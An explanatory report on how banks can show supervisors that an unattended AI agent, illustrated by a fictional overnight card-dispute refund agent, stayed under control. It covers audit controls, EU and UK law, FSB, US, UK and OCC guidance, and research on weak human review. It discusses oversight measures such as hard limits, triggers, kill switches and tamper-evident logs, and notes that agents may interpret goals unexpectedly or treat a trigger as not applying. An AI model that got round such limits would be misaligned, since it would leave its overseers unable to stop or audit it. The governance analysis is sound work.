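# Showing regulators that an AI process was under control when no human was present

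## What does it mean for an AI process to be under control when nobody is watching?

Banks, insurers and investment firms are regulated firms, which means they need a public authority's permission to do business and must follow its rules for as long as they hold that permission. The authority that oversees a firm is its supervisor, and the supervisor's staff who inspect firms are examiners. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers, and the Bank of England oversees the soundness of banks. In the United States, several agencies share the work, including the Federal Reserve. Examiners see only a small part of what any firm does, and for the rest they rely on what the firm can show them.

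For a long time, much of that evidence came from people. A clerk checked the form, a manager signed it, and the examiner could look at the signature and question the manager. Firms now also run unattended AI processes, in which an AI system acts without a person approving or watching each action as it happens. There is no signature, so the firm has to show in other ways that the process was under control.

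Banks have run overnight payments on ordinary software for decades, and they have long used AI models to score things. A scoring model might take the details of a card payment and return a 3% probability of fraud, and a fixed rule or an employee then decides what to do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as calling software or moving money. Given the goal of settling a customer's complaint about a card charge, an agent may read the complaint, look up the payment, request a delivery record from the merchant, pay a refund and write to the customer. Nobody fixed the order of those steps beforehand, and the agent may take different ones for the next complaint. In a 2026 review quoted by Banking Dive, Sheldon Mills of the FCA described AI as moving "from recommending to acting". An agent can therefore do harm directly, for example by paying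 out a wrong refund, while a wrong score does harm only if a person or another system acts on it.

### An invented example: the overnight dispute agent

A fictional bank uses an AI agent to settle card disputes, in which a cardholder objects to a charge and wants the money back. All the bank's figures are fictional too. Between 22:00 and 06:00, the agent settles about 4,000 disputes with nobody on shift watching it. It may refund up to $200 a case and refunds $30 on average.

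A usual night therefore costs about $120,000 in refunds. If all 4,000 cases went to the limit, the night would cost $800,000. The total could go even higher, because the $200 limit restricts the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. A fault that made the agent pay the same dispute repeatedly could push the total past $800,000 without a single payment over $200. The pace also matters, since 4,000 cases in eight hours is about one every seven seconds.

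### What auditors mean by control

Auditors use "under control" in a narrower sense than everyday speech, and theirs is more useful here. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action or outcome, and a process is under control when it has suitable controls and they work. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), a plain-language introduction from a US auditors' organisation, takes its definition from COSO, a joint committee whose framework many companies use. COSO describes internal control as a process "designed to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives".

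A preventive control stops an unwanted event. One example for the dispute agent is payment software that blocks any refund above $200. A detective control finds unwanted events afterwards, as when a program compares every refund with the list of open disputes and flags any refund that matches none. A corrective control fixes the problems that detective controls find, according to *Key Terms*, the glossary of a McGraw Hill auditing textbook. For the dispute agent, this is a procedure for recovering a duplicate refund and reopening the case.

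Timing changes how useful each kind of control is. If the comparison of refunds with disputes runs at 09:00, a fault that began at 22:05 goes undetected all night, and the detective control reports it after the agent has closed nearly all of its 4,000 cases. The bank might have managed with that delay if a clerk had been at the next desk. Without a clerk, it has to rely more on prevention, or run its detection during the night and connect it to something that can stop the agent.

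Auditors also distinguish between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether a control would meet its purpose if it worked as specified. Operating effectiveness is whether it did work as specified throughout a stated period. If the payment software checks each refund against the $200 limit but never adds up the refunds on one case, two payments of $150 will pass, which is a design failure. If the check is sound but an engineer switched it off for a test from Tuesday to Thursday, that is an operating failure.

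The distinction between a control's design and its operation affects how much an audit report can show. When a firm buys a service from an outside supplier, as it may well do for its AI agent, the supplier can hire an auditor to report on the supplier's controls. According to the Center for Audit Quality, a "type 1" report covers the description and design of those controls, and a "type 2" report also covers their operating effectiveness. A bank that holds only a type 1 report has evidence that its supplier's controls were well designed, but not that they worked in practice.

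The standard is reasonable assurance, which US securities law defines as as much assurance as careful officials would want in managing their own affairs. The guide lists cost, human error and deliberate misconduct among the reasons for not requiring certainty.

### Why neither a good outcome nor a person's presence proves control

In the earlier example, an engineer switched off the $200 check, and on Tuesday night the agent happened to pay no refund above $200. The totals looked like Monday's and no customer complained, but the bank had no preventive control over the size of its refunds. Auditing standards allow for this situation. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the rule that US auditors follow when they examine a public company's controls over its accounts, states that a material weakness (a gap serious enough that a significant error could get through) may exist even when the accounts contain no significant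 error. If an auditor finds such a weakness, the company's controls cannot count as effective, however accurate the accounts are.

Luck can make both the agent and its controls look better than they are. Suppose a fault affects one dispute in 10,000, independently each time. A night of 4,000 disputes would still have about a 67% chance of passing without it. Conversely, one mistaken refund of $40 does not show that control had failed, because reasonable assurance allows for some errors.

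If the bank put someone in the room to watch, that person would be another control whose design or operation could fail. One clerk watching the dispute agent would have about seven seconds per case. Giving each case two minutes would take 17 people working all night without a break. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, also pointed to speed, telling Reuters in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that agents bring new risks primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace".

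The Center for Audit Quality observes that the people who operate control systems make mistakes, and that fraud, collusion or a manager's override can defeat a well-designed control. McGraw Hill says a control has a deficiency in operation when the person performing it lacks the authority or qualifications to perform it effectively. A night clerk who can see refunds going out but isn't allowed to stop them lacks that authority.

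Still, a clerk who knows the business may notice that something seems wrong even when no rule covers it, such as forty disputes in one night phrased in almost the same words. A bank that runs the agent unattended needs another way to catch such things, or an argument that it can tolerate missing them.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect, as when an agent drafts refunds overnight and a clerk releases them in the morning. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person monitors the process and has the authority and practical ability to intervene, like an operator with a live display and a stop button. The invented bank uses neither arrangement. An engineer who sleeps at home until an alarm wakes her is a borderline case. If she needs ten minutes to reach a keyboard, the agent closes about 80 more disputes before she can intervene. Some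 laws require human oversight of certain automated decisions, which is not the same as requiring a person to watch every one.

### How common are such processes?

AI agents are common in finance, but those that move money with nobody watching are still rare. The most careful figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, which the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had agents in use, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

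Most of those agents support decisions that people make. About 46% of the firms had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. These categories don't show which agents run unattended, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may or may not have somebody watching it. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as making trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The dispute agent does two of those three, so the invented bank is ahead of nearly all the real ones in the survey.

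A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in computer security, seems at first to point the other way. Banking Dive summed it up as 62% of financial firms having deployed agents, with 93% of those firms giving them autonomy. The report itself, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), breaks the 93% down:

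| Autonomy granted to agents | Share of respondents whose organisations use agents |
|---|---|
| None: people make all decisions | 7% |
| Limited: the agent performs tasks under active human oversight | 55% |
| Conditional: the agent acts alone in low-risk cases, within guardrails | 33% |
| High: the agent acts alone even for critical actions | 5% |

More than half of the 93% is therefore what the report calls the classic "human in the loop" model. Only the last two rows, which total 38%, come close to an unattended process. Together they make up roughly a quarter of all respondents, and the "high" row alone makes up about 3%, close to the British 2%.

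The sample also calls for some caution. The survey ran online from 15 January to 1 March 2026 and drew 340 responses from professionals worldwide, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release of 9 June, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026). The Alliance recruited respondents through its membership, partner organisations and industry events. Anjuna, which sells software for governing AI agents, commissioned the survey. The percentages are shares of respondents, several of whom may work for the same firm.

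Part of the problem is that the word "agent" has no settled meaning. The Alliance defined it broadly enough to include simple task-oriented bots. In December 2025, Reuters reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, compared with the 62% and 80% in the two surveys. Some of that difference must come from who answered and some from what they understood an agent to be. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption cautiously because there is no clear definition.

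### Which risks, and whose job

Banks classify risks by type, and two types matter for the dispute agent. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used, as when the agent misreads complaints in Spanish and turns down valid claims. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, as when a network fault sends the same payment instruction twice. Both kinds of failure can happen on the same night. Supervisors wrote their early guidance on model risk with statistical models in mind, so how far it applies to an agent is a separate question. On operational risk, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have further shown how difficult AI agents are to control, and that developments in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent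 threat to financial stability.

Responsibility for these risks usually falls to three groups, which bankers call the three lines of defence. The business that runs the process, here the card operations department, owns the risk and operates most of the controls. The risk function sets standards, challenges the business and often carries out validation, an independent check that a model or system is fit for its intended use. Internal audit examines the work of both and reports to the board. None of these groups has to be present overnight, but each must do work beforehand or afterwards that leaves evidence.

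### The next morning

At 09:00 an examiner arrives and asks whether the agent was allowed to act overnight. The bank should be able to say who approved it, for which kinds of dispute and up to what amount, and show that the approved version was the one that ran. Approval in advance is an old idea. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, as the Center for Audit Quality summarises it, requires public companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation covers a class of transactions, so a manager does not have to approve each one.

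A list of 4,000 refunds, none above $200, does not prove that a $200 limit held. As with the switched-off check, the list would look the same if the limit had been off and the process had never tried to issue a larger refund. The examiner will want to see that the limit was in force all night and that it was a hard limit, meaning a restriction that ordinary software enforces outside the AI model and that the model cannot change.

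A firm should be able to name the alarm that a fault would have triggered, the person it would have reached, and the kill switch (a tested means of stopping the process and preventing further actions) that person could have used. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) similarly argues that banks should settle who can intervene, the limits of the delegation and the consequences of an error before they delegate anything. Many firms would struggle to do this. DIGIT reported that 94% of the British firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, nearly a third of respondents skipped the question of whether their organisation had suffered an AI-related security incident, and 21% of those who answered it could not say.

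To show that the agent was under control, the bank needs to be able to reconstruct what it did overnight. An examiner might pick one refund, $140 at 03:12, and ask what the agent had read, which systems it called, what they returned and which rules applied at that minute. The 1977 Act makes a similar demand. It requires companies to keep records that maintain accountability for their assets, compare those records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals, and act on any differences. An agent's records also have to be kept in a tamper-evident log, which is built so that later alteration or deletion can be detected. If the bank has no such record of the refund, it cannot fill the gap by asking staff, because nobody was on duty.

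## Does any rule require a human to be present?

No general rule in the EU or the UK requires a bank to have a person watching while an AI process runs. The closest rules require a firm to name people who can oversee a system, or to give customers access to a person after a decision goes against them. The applicable rule depends on what the process decides, so the invented bank has to sort its overnight disputes by type before it can say which ones the process may handle unattended.

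### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, that class covers AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027.

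Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How much of this is required depends on the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

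Neither article requires a person to approve each credit score. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a watch list, Article 14 does generally require two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Since the legislators wrote that rule only for biometric identification, they presumably didn't intend it to cover credit scoring.

Article 14 refers to oversight during the period of use, and a lender would struggle to meet it if its scoring system ran all night while every overseer was asleep and unreachable. The lender would have a much better case if an engineer were on call with the authority and the means to stop the system. Courts have not had to decide how available overseers must be, because the duties are not yet in force.

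The dispute agent probably falls outside the Act's high-risk class. Deciding whether a card charge was valid is not assessing creditworthiness, and the Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category. That would change if the bank let the agent use a customer's disputes to revise a credit score.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, applies to the dispute agent whatever its class under the AI Act. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

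Article 22 requires a person to take part in the decision before it takes effect, unless one of the three situations applies. In those situations, the process can run with nobody present, and a person gets involved later, when a customer asks.

A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by having a person make the final decision. In the SCHUFA case, a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to.

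The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of weak human review in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

UK law used to match the EU's, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. A firm may make most significant decisions without it and no longer has to fit one of the three situations, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

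The UK therefore allows ordinary decisions to be made without meaningful human involvement, while the EU prohibits this unless an exception applies. In either place, a seven-second glance from a night clerk would hardly count as meaningful involvement, so a bank that relied on one would still owe its customers the safeguards for automated decisions.

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. Regulation E, the federal rule on errors in debit card and other electronic payments, sets deadlines for investigating a customer's claim and requires a written explanation when the bank finds no error. It does not require that a person do the investigating.

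### What the Financial Stability Board advises

Supervisors can expect more than the law requires. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft advice on AI on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Its 12 practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The tenth calls for human supervision in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each use.

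The June draft, FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes four arrangements for oversight:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person approves every decision. The draft suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives health insurance claims as an example.
- AI-in-the-loop: AI helps with the monitoring and sends alerts to people, who stay in control.
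- Human-on-the-loop: a person intervenes periodically or only when necessary, as when a chatbot hands over a frustrated customer.
- Human-in-command: people decide how much autonomy the system has, set its guardrails and manage its overall effects. The draft aims this form at highly autonomous AI, including agents.

The draft also counts two mechanisms as forms of oversight, a kill switch and a way for customers to appeal.

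The draft uses "human-on-the-loop" loosely. The dispute agent might qualify by leaving doubtful cases for a clerk to decide in the morning, even if nobody could stop the agent at 03:00. It would not qualify under the stricter meaning, in which a person monitors the process and can intervene in practice. A bank that tells an examiner it has a human on the loop should say which meaning it is using.

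The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft as favouring human-in-command for agents, because checking decisions one by one does not scale. In one of the draft's case studies, a large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, far too many for people to check individually. Its agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each rule before it goes live. The bank reported that its fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though this was the result of the system as a whole and perhaps other changes.

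The draft suggests stricter controls where agents handle customers' money, including human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, and restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person carries out the payment. The invented bank's agent pays refunds itself. The bank could defend this by pointing to the $200 limit, but it would need to explain to its supervisor why it had not followed the suggestion to have a person make the payment.

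According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB went further in the final version. It advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. The June draft mentioned approval "at appropriate checkpoints", but only as one item in a list of steps that some institutions take. The FSB also replaced a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

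A trigger suits an overnight process better than a general call for oversight because ordinary software can enforce it. The dispute agent might have to stop and queue a case if the claim exceeds $200, the customer has already had three refunds that month, or the merchant's records contradict the customer's account. The agent then moves on to other cases, and nobody needs to be awake. But the bank must justify each threshold and show that the agent could not decide for itself that a trigger did not apply.

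### The disagreement over human-in-the-loop

Officials disagree about how much human approval is worth. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important. On that view, making a named executive answerable for the agent's limits and results does more for control than having a clerk click "approve" thousands of times.

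The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also said in its September report that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

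Neither of these positions treats a signature as proof of control, but they differ over what a firm should spend its money on. The committee was concerned with automated decisions about individuals, where somebody may need to hear a customer's side. An accountable executive can't do that for each of 4,000 customers. But a well-informed person reviewing single cases may never see a fault that shows up only in the nightly total.

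The FSB has not settled how much review is enough. Its June draft described its practices as a menu and said it did not intend to impose a prescriptive approach. Banks can therefore choose their own triggers for review, but they have no fixed standard to point to if an examiner disagrees with their choice.

### How well people oversee automated systems

Experiments give the sceptics plenty of support. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same events 97% of the time. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

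Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly, respectively.

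Neither experiment involved bank clerks, and the radiologists saw far more errors than a clerk reviewing a good agent would. The clerk probably wouldn't be better at catching errors, because someone who has just approved 200 correct refunds in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI outperformed people, but the two together tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI.

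### Does weak review mean that a bank can drop it?

A clerk who misses most errors can still reduce the total, as long as they correct more decisions than they wrongly overturn. Suppose the dispute agent gets 40 of its 4,000 cases wrong each night, and the clerk reviews all 4,000 but catches only one error in five. The clerk removes 8 errors. If the clerk also wrongly overturns one in 100 of the 3,960 correct decisions, that adds about 40 errors, and the night ends with about 72 instead of 40. If the clerk wrongly overturns only one in 1,000, the total falls to about 36.

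At that catch rate, reviewers break even if they wrongly reverse about one in every 500 correct decisions. A bank that wants to remove its reviewers should measure both rates, for example by planting cases with known answers in their queue. Without those figures, the bank can cite only the general finding that human review is weak, which isn't evidence about its own process.

An error count also gives every error the same weight. A clerk who misses a wrongly refused $25 claim may still notice the agent paying one dispute fifty times, and that catch could prevent a larger loss than all the others combined. A bank can learn very little about such rare faults from experimental averages, so without the clerk it needs another control for them, such as a limit on refunds per case.

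Researchers who distrust human oversight have not generally concluded that machines should run unsupervised. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that any proposed oversight works, before going ahead. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, which would make poor oversight a reason to give an agent less to do.

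The weakness of review therefore shows only that a bank should not count an untested reviewer as much evidence of control. A customer who is legally entitled to human intervention keeps that right even if the bank's reviewers are bad at it, and the bank has to improve them.

### Which overnight disputes need a person

Data protection law may restrict a decision about a small card dispute if the decision is significant enough. Paying a claim in full gives customers what they asked for, so they seem to need no protection from it. A refusal, however, may deny customers money to which they have a legal right, and $200 matters a great deal to someone with $250 in the account. The law does not set a particular sum above which a decision is significant, so the cautious course is to treat every refusal, including a partial refund, as significant.

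On that assumption, the agent's work divides roughly as follows.

| What the agent does overnight | Customer protected by EU law | Customer protected by UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Collects records and asks the merchant for proof of delivery | Unattended | Unattended |
| Pays a claim in full, up to $200 | Unattended | Unattended |
| Refuses all or part of a claim | A person decides, unless an exception applies | Unattended, with a person available afterwards |
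| Refuses a claim on the basis of health data, such as a clinic's invoice | A person decides, except under narrow conditions | A person decides, except under narrow conditions |
| Closes the account of a customer it suspects of false claims | A person decides, unless an exception applies | Lawful unattended with safeguards, but hard to defend |

An EU bank would most likely defend automated refusals under the exception for automation that is necessary for its contract with the customer. EU data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly and ask whether a less intrusive method would work. Human review probably would work here. If 600 of the 4,000 disputes end in a refusal, reviewing those at two minutes each would take 20 hours, which three clerks could finish in one day shift.

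Waiting until morning doesn't have to break the deadlines either. EU and UK payment law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The agent can pay the clear cases at 03:00 and leave its proposed refusals for the clerks, who still have the day to overturn them before the refunds are due.

The clerks must then make real decisions. After SCHUFA, if they draw strongly on the agent's recommendation, the recommendation itself may count as the automated decision, and the bank has the same problem as before. Two minutes may be too little time to decide a contested claim. The FSB's June draft advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve what an agent recommends. If the clerks uphold all 600 refusals every morning, the bank should find out whether the refusals are all correct or the clerks aren't reading the files.

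## Do model-risk rules cover an autonomous AI process?

Britain's model-risk rules are broad enough to cover an AI agent, Canada's will be when they take effect in 2027, and Singapore has proposed guidelines that mention agents by name. The main US guidance leaves agents out. If the invented bank ran its dispute agent in London and New York, British supervisors would probably expect an independent validation of it, but US model-risk guidance contains no such expectation for agents. Examiners in either city could still ask how the bank keeps the agent under control.

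### What model-risk management asks for

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. Banks' models had badly underestimated losses on mortgage securities in the financial crisis. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Software that reads a card payment and returns a 3% probability of fraud fits that definition well.

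A bank that follows the method enters its fraud model in an inventory, which lists every model with its purpose, owner and known limits. It then ranks the model by materiality, meaning how much of the business relies on the output and what the output is for. A model that screens every card payment ranks much higher than one that picks customers for a marketing email. The developers document the data they used, the assumptions they made and the tests they ran, in enough detail for someone else to check.

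People who did not build the model then validate it. They examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits the job. They also compare its outputs with what happened, for example by checking whether about 3% of the payments that scored 3% turned out to be fraud. The bank keeps making that comparison after launch because customers and fraudsters change their habits.

Throughout, the bank needs "effective challenge", the supervisors' term for critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. If the card department can ignore a validator's report, the validator is not providing effective challenge.

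None of this work requires a person to be present while the model runs, so the method looks well suited to an unattended process.

### The US guidance leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and the OCC dropped its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

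The new guidance, SR 26-2, keeps the inventory, validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but gives banks more flexibility. The timing of reviews now depends on the model, whereas banks were expected to review each one at least once a year under SR 11-7. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

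Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, notes that the definition of a model is narrower than in 2011. A model is now a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that does not apply such theories. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

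The dispute agent is therefore outside SR 26-2, both because it produces refunds and letters rather than estimates and because the footnote excludes agents. The $200 hard limit is also outside, because it is a fixed rule in ordinary software. If the agent looks up the bank's fraud score before it pays a refund, that score still counts as a model. Even an excellent model-risk file on the overnight process could therefore cover the fraud score but omit the agent that decides on refunds and the limit that stops it from overpaying.

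Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The bank must therefore choose the controls for the agent and defend its choice. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could name the person who should answer for an examiner's finding about an agent. Under SR 11-7, each model had named people responsible for it.

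The agencies have said they want to learn more before deciding what to do. In April the OCC announced that the three agencies would issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including AI agents. The request would impose no rules, but Orrick (2026) noted that the answers may inform what supervisors expect later. In June The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described the request as a plan, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

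State officials have been less willing to wait. American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published in September for examining banks' AI. State attorneys general went to Congress the same month. Pape (2026) writes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

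### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Following an executive order published in October, the OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This definition would include a fraud-scoring model from ten years ago, whereas in AI research "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. In practice, the framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the others. The OCC disclosed that it had used SI to help prepare the document and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

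The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The right-hand column below applies each one to the invented bank.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | What they might look for at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | A document that permits refunds up to $200 and rules out closing accounts |
| Risk | The consequences if an action is wrong | An estimate of the worst possible night, including repeated refunds on one dispute |
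| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The $200 hard limit and restrictions on which records the agent can open |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The names of the responsible executive and the engineer on call |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure | A tested kill switch and a plan for clerks to take over the queue |
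| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to work | Test results, logs and internal audit reports |

The assurance pillar is close to what auditors call operating effectiveness. A bank with a well-written policy and a sensible limit would do well on purpose and control, but would have little to show under assurance if it had never tested the limit or kept a record of it.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC also uses the stricter meaning of human-on-the-loop. Clerks who review the agent's doubtful cases in the morning would therefore not count as a human on the loop.

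#### How the risk tiers work

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the AI, and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

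Morrison Foerster lists other factors that a bank may consider, such as whether an action is reversible, how it affects customers and what the system has permission to do. These factors conflict for the dispute agent. Each refund is small, and the bank can often recover a duplicate. But the agent starts payments with nobody watching, and they could total more than $800,000 in a night. The bank can reverse a wrongful refusal only if the customer complains, and some customers will give up on a $40 dispute.

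A cautious bank would put the agent in a high tier. It could then argue for a lower tier by changing the process so that its use of the same AI model is less risky. For example, a hard limit of $150,000 on the night's total would leave room for the usual $120,000 and cut the worst case by more than four-fifths.

#### What force it has

The OCC wrote that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported. A bank therefore cannot fail the framework, but an examiner can draw on any part of it for questions. The OCC still requires banks to operate safely, soundly and within the law, and a bank that can't explain how it would stop its agent has a problem under that older requirement.

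Examiners had started asking banks about AI before the framework came out. In June, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in an article carried by The Daily Record, that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. The examiners also asked about guardrails and kill switches, who had authority to intervene, and what the bank would do if a supplier's system was breached. By October, US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but the questions closely match the framework's pillars.

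### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, set out its approach in Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), which took effect on 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the risk when a model performs poorly. They apply to banks, mostly larger ones, that have the PRA's permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. A supervisory statement is not law, but it sets out what the PRA expects of banks, and the PRA has made no promise, like the one in SR 26-2, to withhold criticism.

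SS1/23 also defines a model more broadly, allowing both inputs and outputs to be qualitative, so a system that reads a written complaint and returns "refund" or "refuse" can be a model. The dispute agent is probably a model, at least when it makes decisions. The letters it writes and the records it requests from merchants are less clearly a model's output, but a sensible bank would include them in the file anyway.

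The PRA has applied SS1/23 to AI rather than writing separate guidance. On 20 and 22 October 2025 it met chief risk officers from 21 firms to discuss how to apply the statement to AI and machine learning. It presented its thinking there and published the slides a month later (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The slides included supervisors' observations on how firms were complying, which showed firms that the PRA was already checking their AI against the principles.

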